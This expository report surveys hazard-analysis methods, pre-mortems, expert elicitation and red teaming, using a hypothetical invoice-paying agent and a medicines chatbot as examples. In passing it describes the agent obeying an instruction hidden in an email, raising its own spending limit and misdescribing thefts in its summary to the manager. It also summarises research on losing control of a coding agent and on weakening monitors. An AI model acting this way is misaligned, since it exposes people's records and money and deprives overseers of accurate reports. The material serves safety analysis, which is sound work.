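An analyst who builds a fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works down to its causes. In *Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga trace the method to Bell Labs in the 1960s, where engineers used it to study a ballistic missile. Gates connect each event to the causes below it. An AND gate means that all the causes must occur to produce the event, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

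Suppose the event at the top is "the agent pays a fake invoice". This happens if the invoice fools the agent AND nobody stops the payment. Nobody stops it if the amount is too small to need approval OR the manager approves it without checking. If 2% of fake invoices fool the agent, half are for $5,000 or less, and the manager waves through one in ten of the rest, the chance that a fake invoice gets paid is:

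0.02 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.011, or 1.1%

Analysts also look for minimal cut sets. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) defines these as the smallest sets of basic events that can together cause the top event. The two here are a fooled agent with a small invoice and a fooled agent with a careless approval. If the manager had to approve every payment, the first would disappear and the chance of the top event would fall to 0.2%.

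That calculation assumes that the manager is as careful with invoices that fooled the agent as with any others. But she relies on the agent's description, and an agent that has fallen for a fake invoice will describe it as a routine bill. If she approves nine in ten of these, 1.9% of fake invoices get paid, and requiring her approval for every payment only reduces that to 1.8%.

The oxygen supplier isn't in this tree, because an unpaid bill can't cause the agent to pay a fake one. To find the danger of not paying the supplier, the analyst would need a second tree with a different event at the top. Analysts can also end a branch early with a diamond, the symbol for an undeveloped event, where they lack information or think a cause isn't important enough to pursue. They might do this for a supplier's hacked email account, even though a hacker could use it to send fake invoices from a genuine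 address. The diamond at least shows reviewers what the analysts set aside.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

FMEA works in the opposite direction, from the parts of a system up to the harm. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes how hospitals use it. A team with varied expertise draws a flow chart of a process and lists the ways each step could fail, with causes and effects. The team then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. It multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, which it uses to decide what to fix first.

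For the payment agent, part of the table might look like this:

| Step | Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the email | Files the oxygen bill as spam | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |
| Check the supplier | Accepts a fake invoice | 7 | 4 | 5 | 140 |
| Pay the bill | Pays the same bill twice | 4 | 5 | 3 | 60 |
| Record the payment | Enters it under the wrong budget | 2 | 9 | 9 | 162 |

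Going through the steps in order revealed the unpaid oxygen bill, which the fault tree left out, but its risk priority number is only half that of a bookkeeping error. Suppose each bookkeeping error costs $20 to correct and the agent makes 100 a year, for a total of $2,000. Suppose also that an unpaid oxygen bill has a one in 1,000 chance of killing someone in a given year, and that the company values that loss at $20 million. The expected loss from the oxygen bill is then $20,000 a year, ten times that from bookkeeping errors.

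Shebl and colleagues explain why this happens. The scores only rank failures. An 8 for severity is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning. In the example, a death gets only five times the severity score of a misfiled payment. The product also responds unevenly to changes. A failure that scores 3 for severity and 8 and 8 on the other two scales has the same risk priority number, 192, as one that scores 8 for severity and 3 and 8 on the others. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the first failure's number but only 24 to the second's.

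A team can avoid the worst of this by reviewing every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product of its ratings. That helps only if the team recognises how severe the failure is. Someone who doesn't know what the supplier delivers might write "late fee" as the effect of the unpaid bill and rate its severity 2.

### HAZOP

Chemical engineers developed HAZOP in the 1960s and 1970s. A team picks one part of a process and writes down what that part should do. It then combines this intention with a set of guide words to generate possible deviations, and looks for the causes and consequences of each. The textbook chapter *HAZOP* describes the aim as stimulating the participants' imagination. For the agent, the intention might be to pay every genuine invoice once, in full and on time.

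| Guide word | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No | The agent doesn't pay a genuine invoice | The oxygen supplier stops deliveries |
| More | The agent pays the same invoice 50 times | The company can't pay its nurses |
| As well as | The agent pays the invoice and also obeys an instruction hidden in the email | A stranger receives residents' medical records |
| Part of | The agent pays the invoice but doesn't record it | Someone pays it again |
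| Reverse | The agent demands money from the supplier | The supplier cancels the contract |
| Other than | The agent does something unrelated, such as raising its own spending limit | Large payments no longer need approval |

A team can easily miss the hidden instruction in an FMEA, because the agent can carry out every step correctly and still do something extra. The guide word "as well as" prompts the team to look for extra actions. "Other than" helps less. Primatech, a consultancy, defines it as no part of the intention happening and something quite different happening instead, which is nearly as vague as a catch-all category. In response, one team might write "pays the wrong supplier", while another thinks of the spending limit. Primatech also warns that teams who pick deviations by rote from a standard set will probably miss important ones.

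A HAZOP is less useful when the intention itself is dangerous. Suppose the company tells the agent to withhold payment from any supplier it has a dispute with. The oxygen supplier sends an incorrect bill, the manager disputes it, and the agent withholds payment as instructed. The deliveries then stop, although nothing has deviated from the plan.

### STPA

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that many modern accidents happen without any part breaking. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting it after maintenance when an unexpected chemical reaction began to produce gas. An automatic system closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare (the exhaust gas system), but this also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor burst. The protective equipment had worked as its designers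 intended. Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control, in which a broken part is only one of the things that can go wrong.

STPA has four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the care homes, the losses might be the death of a resident, the theft of money and the exposure of medical records. One hazard would be that a home has no supplier for something its residents need to survive.

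Next, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows the commands that pass between parts of the system and the information that comes back. The manager controls the agent through instructions, approvals and a command to stop. The agent controls the bank account through payment orders. The manager learns what has happened from the agent's evening summary.

In the third step, the analysts go through each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

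| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The agent doesn't order payment of the oxygen bill |
| Giving it causes harm | The manager tells the agent to withhold payment from every supplier in a dispute |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The manager stops the agent after it has emptied the account |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The agent goes on withholding payment after the dispute is over |

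Finally, they write scenarios to explain how each unsafe command could happen. The manager might stop the agent too late because she sees nothing until the evening. If someone has tricked the agent, its summary may also describe the thefts as ordinary payments. Neither scenario involves a faulty component, and an alert sent directly by the bank could address both.

A good HAZOP team could find some of the same problems by adding "late" to its guide words. STPA's main advantage in this example is that it applies the same questions to the manager's commands as to the agent's, so the analysts have to consider whether her instructions are dangerous.

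### Harms that nobody names at the start

Fault trees and STPA both begin with harms that someone has already named. If the care company lists only financial losses, its analysts can follow every step of STPA correctly and never mention a death. They will note that the agent might not pay the oxygen supplier, but they will trace the consequences only as far as a late fee. No later step prompts them to add a loss to the list.

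FMEA starts from a system's parts and HAZOP from its design intentions, so a team using either can discover a new kind of harm. But someone still has to think of that harm when filling in the effects column. If no one does, the failure that causes it may get a low severity score, which is harder for a reviewer to notice than a missing row.

The boundary of the analysis can exclude a harm too. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the NRC's manual on the method, calls the choice of a system's outer boundary vitally important because it determines how comprehensive the analysis is. If the care company draws the boundary around its accounts office, the residents are outside it. The resulting diagram can still look complete, much as shortened fault trees did to the students and mechanics whom Fischhoff and colleagues tested.

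This weakness is easier to correct than most because the list of losses is short. A nurse who would never read a table of 200 failures could read a list of three losses and immediately notice that none of them mentioned the residents.

### Two hospital teams and one process

If a method reliably finds failures, two competent teams using it on the same process should produce similar lists. Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, tested this at an English hospital trust. Two teams separately analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that can damage the kidneys and hearing. Each team had seven members, including a senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse, and met four times for 90 minutes.

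Each team listed 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The teams disagreed on the risk priority number for all 17. The table shows five of them.

| Failure | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient gets the drug | 12 | 168 |
| Staff fill in the wrong form | 16 | 160 |
| Doctor prescribes the wrong dose | 80 | 160 |
| Nurse gives the drug at the wrong time | 100 | 576 |
| Doctor doesn't check the test results | 168 | 280 |

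The two teams also ranked the failures differently, and no failure appeared in both top fives. This matters more than if one team had given higher scores throughout, because teams use the scores to rank failures. Team 1 gave its lowest score to treating the wrong patient, ranking it below filling in the wrong form, so a manager working down the list would reach it last. Perhaps the team thought that nurses rarely treat the wrong patient or that someone would quickly notice if they did.

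Each team's members influenced what it noticed. The team with four pharmacists included two separate pharmacy reviews in its map of the process, and the team with a laboratory manager made laboratory analysis its own step.

Shebl and colleagues later compared the lists with incidents that staff had reported over three years. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of kinds that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had thought of. The researchers also asked 56 healthcare professionals to comment on the lists. Only three replied, but one pointed out that the teams had left out failure to check for allergies, which can be fatal.

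These results give little support to the idea that people avoid severe outcomes. The teams missed both a very common failure and a potentially deadly one, and they tended to overestimate the harm from the failures they listed. They mostly gave severity scores between five and seven, but the matching incidents had caused minor harm at most. Incident reports are an imperfect check, though, because staff don't report everything and three years may be too short for the rarest disasters to happen.

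An omitted dose, like an unpaid oxygen bill, is a required action that nobody took. The guide word "no" and the first row of the STPA table would both have prompted the teams to consider omitted doses, but Shebl didn't test either method on this process.

Other hospital research gives no stronger evidence that FMEA finds every failure. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* reports 378 possible failures in one unit and 184 in another, and concludes that the method is highly capable of identifying all of them, but a long list doesn't show that nothing was missed. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that even the way team members' scores are combined can change the ranking of failures. They suggest that members discuss their differences and agree on a score, which may bring out reasons that an average would hide.

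### What later accidents show

Accidents are a harsher test of a hazard analysis, because investigators can check whether it included the cause. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and say that neither HAZOP nor FMEA is guaranteed to find every hazard. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012) reports that investigations of industrial disasters have found hazards that review meetings missed, and that a "check the box" mentality persists.

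Leveson describes a fertilizer plant accident that Jamal and colleagues studied in 2022. Before the plant's carbon dioxide removal system began operating, an experienced team carried out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) that produced 436 recommended actions, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. Nobody noticed that a valve supplying seal gas had to close whenever a unit called the methanator shut down, and this oversight contributed to a hydrogen fire.

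A second team of experts then applied STPA to the same design without knowing about the fire. Both methods identified physical problems such as blocked valves. Leveson says the most significant difference was that the HAZOP had not adequately considered some other causes. She calls this the most scientific comparison of the two methods, and points out that many others compare expert HAZOP teams with people new to STPA.

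The comparison still favours STPA because Jamal and colleagues chose a system in which a HAZOP had already missed something important. A fairer test would use plants chosen without regard to their accident records, since a HAZOP may have found dangers at other plants that STPA would have missed. Leveson, who developed STPA, is also not a neutral judge.

The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that says it has led many thousands of HAZOPs, claims that a well-run study finds nearly all the major accident scenarios in advance. It says the usual reason for missing one is that the client didn't agree to a study of starting up the plant. The first claim is hard to check, because anyone can say after an accident that the study wasn't well run. Studying start-up is sensible, though, and the Moerdijk reactor did explode during a restart.

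Moerdijk also shows that an analyst using any of the four methods can dismiss a real hazard because of a false belief. Operators and designers believed that ethylbenzene, the liquid they used to warm the reactor, could not react with the catalyst inside. Tests had once supported this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. An analyst who shared the belief could have written "runaway reaction" in the right place and then dismissed it as impossible. Similar incidents had occurred at other Shell sites, so the company's own records would have been more useful than another set of prompts.

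### Applying the methods to AI

Researchers have only recently begun to use STPA on advanced AI systems. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Rismani and colleagues from 2024 and by Mylius from 2025, which focused on the loss of a developer's intellectual property. The 2026 paper examines how an AI company could lose control of an agent that writes its software. It uses public documents to reconstruct a typical company and assumes that the company already monitors its agents, restricts what they can run and has people review their code.

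Carlucci and colleagues first used a related method called STECA to check whether published safety frameworks and laws put someone in charge of each control. They could find nobody in charge of four kinds of task, including assessing catastrophic risk and pausing a model. The documents named someone who could expand the use of a model but no one who could reduce it. The researchers note that companies may have assigned these jobs without saying so publicly.

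With STPA, they identified the danger that staff might stop an agent only after it has done harm. The decision to stop it might have to pass through too many people, or the warning might wait in a queue. The Hugging Face attack fits this scenario because OpenAI discovered its agents' part in it too late to prevent the harm, but many other incidents would fit it too.

A third method, called FRAM, looks for harm that builds up while everyone works more or less normally. It suggested four ways in which safeguards could weaken:

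- Staff relax several controls at once, because the same pressure to work faster affects all of them.
- A new model arrives, but the monitoring still suits the old one.
- The agent's code gradually becomes the standard by which people judge its later code.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with the code, and end up confirming the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

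The care company's manager has the last of these problems when she relies on the agent's summary.

Tests of a model's abilities or tendencies wouldn't find these weaknesses, because they lie in how the company works. STPA therefore adds to the evaluations AI companies usually run, but this doesn't show that it is better than the older methods. Carlucci and colleagues didn't try fault trees, FMEA or HAZOP. They decided against them before they began, arguing that the first two concentrate on failures of individual parts and that HAZOP assumes a well-defined process with no adversary.

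They also did not confirm that any of the weaknesses exist in a real company. They say other analysts would plausibly have produced different hazards from the same documents, and the hospital study gives good reason to believe them. FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it isn't suited to an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

The study shows how the first step of STPA, listing the losses to prevent, limits the rest of the analysis. All six losses are to the developer, such as stolen information or loss of control over its own code. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to understate the stakes, but they treat deaths and the loss of human control over the planet as losses to society, which they place outside the system. They argue that combining the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to act on. That is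 reasonable for one paper, but a company that did only this analysis would have a careful account of how it might lose control of its software and little about what could then happen to people outside the company.

They also declined to rank the hazards, because there is too little public information about how likely or severe each one is. They left the ranking to companies, which have incident records and monitoring data that could help. Attaching probabilities to a fault tree would be just as difficult. Carlucci and colleagues point out that there is no established way to break loss of control into measurable steps, and no past catastrophe from which to estimate a rate.

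### Letting an AI model do the analysis

These methods take a lot of work, and engineers have been trying to automate them since the 1970s. In *Automated HAZOP revisited*, Taylor reports from more than 30 years of experience that automated techniques improve a HAZOP when people use them alongside manual ones, but have not replaced them. Language models now do some of this work. Carlucci and colleagues used one model to suggest scenarios for each unsafe command and another to sort the scenarios into groups. They warn that this could skew which scenarios they considered and doesn't guarantee that they covered everything.

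*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an AI tool for hazard analysis whose developers applied STPA to the tool itself. An engineer would normally analyse the aircraft or medical pump in question and take the software used for the analysis for granted. By treating the software as a system that could cause harm, the developers identified several dangers:

- The tool makes a call to the language model without recording it.
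- It emails a report that still contains unresolved errors.
- Someone tampers with the description of a system to steer the analysis.

They turned these and other hazards into 29 rules for the tool, each of which applies at a specific point in its code.

Such rules make it easier to see how the tool reached its conclusions, but they are less likely to help when the model and its user overlook the same things. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, wrote that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. For an AI tool, that would mean listing the losses it considered at the front of every report, where someone who knows the care homes could see that the list left out the residents.

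## Whether pre-mortems and expert elicitation bring out worse outcomes

A nurse who noticed that the care company's list of losses left out the residents might still say nothing, especially if her manager had written the list. Hazard analysis helps people think of failures, but it does little to get them to share the ones they have thought of. Pre-mortems and structured elicitation try to address that problem. In a pre-mortem, a team assumes its plan has failed and lists the reasons. In structured elicitation, a coordinator follows a fixed procedure to collect and combine the judgements of several experts. In both, people usually write down their own answers before they hear anyone else's.

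### How a pre-mortem works

The psychologist Gary Klein, who also did the research on fire commanders that Hill cites, devised the exercise. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, contrasts it with an ordinary review, in which people say what might go wrong. In a pre-mortem the project has already "died", and they say what did go wrong. Anecdote's *The PreMortem* quotes the steps from a book that Klein published in 2003:

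1. Everyone learns what the plan is.
2. The leader claims to see in a crystal ball that the project has failed completely. The crystal ball is a cheap one, so it doesn't show why.
3. Each person spends three minutes writing down reasons for the failure.
4. The leader goes round the room and takes one reason from each person at a time, until every reason is on the board.
5. The team discusses the two or three reasons that worry it most and arranges another meeting for the rest.
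6. The leader brings the list out again every few months.

Suppose the medicines chatbot team includes a pharmacist who worries that the chatbot could give fatal advice. In an ordinary meeting, the product manager might talk about server capacity for ten minutes, and the pharmacist might decide that her worry is off the subject. In a pre-mortem, she writes it down before the discussion starts, and the leader asks her to read it out.

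EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, describes a stricter version in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*. Participants may not talk while they write, which can take up to 20 minutes. EFCOG suggests inviting "wild card" members from outside the project and advises teams to hold the exercise early, when naming a risk sounds less like blaming a colleague.

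Klein's own examples suggest that the method works mainly by getting people to mention what they already know. Collins retells one in *The premortem*, about software for planning air campaigns. During the pre-mortem, a team member who had been silent until then pointed out that the program would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention. McDermott (2023) describes a class in which Klein gave people time to read the agenda and then asked for questions or comments. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events but, like everyone else, said nothing.

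A pre-mortem is less suited to finding a danger that nobody present knows about. The leader also asks people to explain a failure without telling them what it was. Klein's script and EFCOG's version both describe disasters for the team. In Klein's, the team members have stopped speaking to each other and the company has stopped speaking to its sponsors. In EFCOG's, the project is late and over budget, with lawsuits and dismissals. Someone on the chatbot team could follow either script and write "nobody used it" or "a rival launched first". The leader could instead announce that patients have died, but only if the leader had already thought of the missing outcome. A simple change would be to have people write down what happened, and to whom, before they explain why.

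### What improved by 30%

People who recommend pre-mortems often say that the technique improves foresight by 30%. The figure comes from a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which Collins says is the only research that Klein's article cites. The claim grew as others repeated it:

| Account | What increased by about 30% |
|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues, according to Collins | The number of reasons people gave for an outcome |
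| Klein | The ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" |
| EFCOG | The ability to identify risks, by "up to" 30% |

Mitchell and colleagues counted reasons but did not assess their quality. If one group gives 10 reasons for a failed launch and another gives 13, the extra three could be the fatal advice and two other serious dangers, or three ways of saying that the marketing was poor. To judge whether the reasons were correct, a researcher would have to know why the event happened.

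Mitchell and colleagues varied whether an outcome was certain separately from when it happened, and found that people gave more reasons for an outcome when it was certain. The point in time wasn't what mattered, although Klein and others call the technique "prospective hindsight", which suggests that looking back from an imagined future helps. A leader could therefore probably get much the same result by saying "This launch is going to fail. Why?" Certainty plausibly helps because people who are asked why a plan might fail can spend their time arguing that it probably won't.

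### Losing confidence in the plan

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the pre-mortem in 2010. According to Collins, they had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five procedures. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed its pros and cons or only its cons. After the students suggested improvements, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group. The researchers attributed the results both to treating the failure as certain and to focusing on the reasons for it.

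Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop with a different plan. They asked 53 students to consider a university's plan to respond to a security breach by giving everyone five days to change their password or lose network access. Some students imagined that the plan had failed completely, some that it had succeeded completely, and the rest did an unrelated task. Only the pre-mortem group's confidence differed from that of the unrelated-task group. In a second experiment with 43 students, those who did a pre-mortem in a group lost about as much confidence as those who did one alone, though an experiment that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

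Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Nobody carried out either plan, so the researchers couldn't check whether people were overconfident. If a team is 90% sure of its plans and nine in ten of them work, a pre-mortem that lowers its confidence to 70% makes its forecasts less accurate. The rise in confidence after the students suggested improvements is just as hard to interpret. It was justified if the improvements would have worked, but writing them down may simply have reassured people.

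*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports that pre-mortems reduced people's confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but that people doing them tended to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, more than on their own skill or effort. In three studies and a pilot, 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal or solved anagrams. Some imagined doing badly and listed the reasons, while others imagined doing well, imagined a result without being told whether it was good or bad, or were given no such exercise.

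Luck decides many football matches, so some of that blame may have been fair. The chatbot team would have less excuse for blaming outside events. If its members react the same way, they will list a hostile journalist and an unexpected change in the law, but leave out their own failure to ask a pharmacist to check the answers. Outsiders have no reason to protect the team's reputation, which is another argument for EFCOG's wild cards.

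### More reasons, worse outcomes and better decisions

A longer list of reasons may contain nothing worse than a shorter one, and a team can list a disaster without changing what it does. Most studies measure confidence or list length because both are easy to measure.

EFCOG's records cover 39 pre-mortems at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina. These produced 1,232 risks, with between 11 and 60 on each list. After a pre-mortem, a project team would normally go through the work activity by activity, using guide lists, and add anything it had missed. Then it graded the risks. In 19 projects that had reached this stage, 13% of the risks from pre-mortems were high, 6% were force majeure (major events beyond the project's control), and 81% were moderate or low.

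The later reviews found major and minor risks in essentially the same proportions as the pre-mortems. Asking people to imagine a total failure therefore helped the teams list many risks quickly, but those risks were no more severe on average than the ones an ordinary review would add.

EFCOG emphasizes that pre-mortems supplied 313 of the 425 risks in the project registers, or 74%. But the pre-mortem always came first, so teams could name the obvious risks there. If the order had been reversed, the activity review might have supplied most of the risks. The other 112 risks are more informative because the pre-mortem missed them. If 19% of them were also major, about 21 major risks appeared only in the later review. Teams also seem to have dropped or merged many of the risks they named. Pre-mortems for projects produced 34 risks on average, which would be about 650 for 19 projects, but only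 313 reached the registers. EFCOG doesn't explain the difference. Some of the missing risks may have been duplicates, but teams may also have dismissed some.

The best evidence that pre-mortems bring out worse outcomes is an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Each team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a proximity fuse, which sets off the explosive near a target instead of on contact. The plan came from a real project in which several serious risks had gone unnoticed. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used.

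The pre-mortem teams found more risks that the panel considered both creative and plausible. They also found more of the "black swans", the potentially catastrophic risks that the real project had missed. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation based on this work, reports that the pre-mortem did better in three of its hypothesis tests.

This is encouraging, but 101 people in teams of that size make only about 20 teams, all working on one plan. The experiment also doesn't show which part of the exercise helped. In a pre-mortem, unlike in brainstorming, people assume the plan has failed and write alone before they talk. Keysor and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that groups brainstorming together produce fewer distinct ideas than people working separately, so some of the advantage could have come from writing alone. A third set of teams that wrote alone first,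 but didn't assume failure, would have helped to separate the two effects.

An alternative to a pre-mortem is to ask people directly for the worst case. When 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, those who did a pre-mortem gave more reasons for failure than those who were asked for a worst-case scenario. But when 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced about the same number of reasons. The kinds of reasons differed between the methods in both cases, so a team with time for two exercises might do better to try both methods than to repeat one.

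Evidence on whether pre-mortems change decisions is mixed. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, that spent a year making video games. In their pre-mortems, the teams named an average of 17.8 reasons why the project might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent it. One of the main reasons was that the games were too complicated, for example with too many levels, but surprisingly few teams then simplified their game. Similarly, students in the planning experiments wrote down their setbacks but ignored them in their forecasts.

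Army cadets did better with pre-mortems than the game developers did. In timed field exercises, 52 cadets in teams checked their plans with either a pre-mortem or the standard military method. The pre-mortem teams committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and they took no longer to plan or to finish. The cadets acted on their plans within minutes, whereas the game developers would have had to give up features they had designed and presumably liked. A company about to release a product is in a position more like the game developers'.

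### Delphi and the IDEA protocol

Structured elicitation also protects people from each other's influence, but it usually produces an estimate. The best-known version is Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s to collect forecasts from military experts. The experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts answer again, sometimes for several rounds. Anonymity lets a junior expert disagree with a famous one, and lets anyone change their mind without embarrassment.

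The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds a discussion among the experts. For example, the chatbot company might ask ten experts how likely its product is to give someone fatal advice in its first year.

- **Investigate:** Each expert looks at the evidence alone. She writes down the lowest and highest probabilities she finds plausible, her best estimate, and how sure she is that the truth lies between the two limits.
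- **Discuss:** The coordinator shows everyone the answers without names. The group compares evidence and looks for misunderstandings. One expert may have counted only deaths that a court would blame on the chatbot, for example, while another counted every death to which it contributed.
- **Estimate:** Each expert privately gives a second set of answers. Nobody has to agree with the group.
- **Aggregate:** The coordinator combines the second answers, usually by averaging them.

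In this example the company had already thought of fatal advice. Experts who receive a finished list of questions will improve the probabilities without adding outcomes, much as the mechanics in the car study could only put a number beside "all other problems". A Delphi exercise can avoid this by starting with an open question, such as "What could this product do to the people who use it?" Each expert writes a list alone, and the coordinator combines them. The coordinator has to remove duplicates carefully, because merging "tells a patient to stop taking a blood thinner" into "gives inaccurate answers" would hide the specific outcome from the other experts.

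### How averages and votes remove a warning

Suppose nine of the ten experts put the probability of fatal advice at 0.1%. The pharmacist has seen how often patients misunderstand instructions about blood thinners, and says 20%. The coordinator can combine the ten answers in several ways:

| How the coordinator combines the answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Median (midpoint of the answers in order) | 0.1% |
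| Geometric mean (tenth root of the ten answers multiplied together) | 0.17% |
| Ordinary average | 2.09% |
| Highest answer | 20% |

The median would be the same without the pharmacist's answer, so if she is right, it is 200 times too low. But if she is wrong and the other nine are right, the ordinary average is about 21 times too high. A coordinator can't use a formula to determine whether an unusual answer comes from special knowledge or a mistake. Discussion might reveal which it is, if the pharmacist explains what she has seen and the others can question her. The company also needs to see the separate answers and the reasons for them, because a reader who gets only the combined figure can't tell that anyone disagreed.

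Discussion can also remove the warning. The pharmacist may lower her estimate because the others have persuaded her, or because she is tired of being the only one who disagrees. If the group has to reach a consensus, she may accept 0.5% to end the meeting. In the IDEA protocol she gives her second answer in private, which makes giving in less likely but can't prevent it.

Voting can also keep an unusual warning from getting attention after a pre-mortem has brought it out. EFCOG suggests ending a pre-mortem by giving each person about three stickers to place beside the risks that concern them most. If ten people vote on 32 risks, fatal advice may get only the pharmacist's sticker, while late delivery gets eight. Klein's fifth step creates the same problem because the team starts with its two or three greatest concerns, which again lets the majority decide whether an unusual warning gets any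 attention.

The vote helps a team decide which ordinary problems to deal with first, but it is a poor way to handle a risk of death that only one person in the room understands. A team could keep such risks out of the vote and require someone to investigate each one or record a specific reason for ruling it out.

### Asking AI researchers about their own work

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, carried out something close to a mass elicitation by requiring every paper to include a statement of the work's possible positive and negative consequences. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of these statements to identify common themes in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), which analyses all 1,898 statements, reports that the sample contained 300.

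Nanayakkara and colleagues mention areas of impact including bias, privacy, labour and the environment, and *AI Ethics Statements* adds efficiency and robustness. Most of these are familiar subjects of public debate, as the memory view would predict. But these themes show only what researchers wrote about. To find out what they omitted, someone would have to compare the statements with an independent list of dangers. Many of the papers were also about narrow technical questions, so it would have been odd for them to mention a catastrophe.

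The conference's request differed from a pre-mortem in ways that probably encouraged mild answers. Researchers described what might happen, as in the ordinary reviews that Klein wanted to replace. They also put their names to their answers, which were part of papers they wanted accepted. An organizer could test whether these differences matter by asking a random half of the researchers to assume that their work had contributed to a disaster ten years later, and to explain anonymously how it happened. Coders could then compare the severity and length of the two sets of answers.

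Software can also supply the prompts, as the stories about healthcare AI did in *Telling Speculative Stories*. A language model may favour the harms that people already write about most, so a team would do well to make its own lists before using one. Otherwise the model's suggestions could steer everyone in the same direction, as can happen when a manager speaks first.

### Asking experts about severe AI risks

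The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* chose their three greatest concerns, a task much like EFCOG's vote with stickers. A risk that was every expert's fourth greatest concern would have received no votes. Their separate ratings of likelihood and severity reduced this problem and put dangerous capabilities ahead of the risk that had won the vote.

Those ratings were alarming enough to suggest that experts don't avoid severe outcomes once someone has named them, but they provide little evidence about what the panel would have listed without prompting.

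Ratings can leave out specific warnings, such as the panel member's worry about 100 or 200 linked agents. That worry was much closer to the Hugging Face attack than any of the 24 category names, but on a rating form it could only have raised the score for a broad category such as interactions between AI systems. If a study first asked its experts to describe specific failures in private, and then had the whole panel rate those descriptions, a warning like this would get its own rating.

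## Whether red teaming finds failures that lists miss

Experts can warn that linked agents might attack someone, but their ratings can't show whether a particular system would. A red team tests this by trying to make the system fail. The US military used the term in the 1960s for teams that modelled how the Soviet Union would behave, and the term later spread to computer security. An AI red team can consist of people, programs or both.

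Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. In all six exercises, the red team revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Red teaming can therefore find failures that a fixed set of test questions doesn't. It is less clear whether red teaming finds kinds of harm that nobody had listed, because organizers often tell testers what to look for.

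### Choices that limit the search

Before an exercise starts, the organizers decide what to test, who will test it, what access they get, what counts as a failure and when to stop. Each decision rules out some discoveries. Suppose the company behind the medicines chatbot hires a red team before the launch:

| Choice | The company's decision | What the testers could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Test the chatbot in English | Bad advice in other languages |
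| Participants | Ten software engineers | Mistakes that only a pharmacist would recognise |
| Access | Ordinary user accounts | Failures that a filter happens to be hiding |
| What counts as a failure | Any answer that breaks company policy | Advice that follows the policy but harms a particular patient |
| When to stop | After two days | Failures that appear only after weeks of use |

In an early large exercise, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers to try to get harmful replies from Anthropic's models in conversation. They deliberately didn't define "harmful", and gave the workers only a short list of example topics. The workers made 38,961 attempts.

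The search was less open-ended than it sounds, because about 50 people made 80% of the attempts. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, or less than $2 each, so they had a reason to choose subjects on which the models failed quickly. Feffer and colleagues report that some did keep returning to the same easy risks. The researchers also encouraged workers to choose topics within their own "risk tolerance", which may have steered them away from some of the worst subjects.

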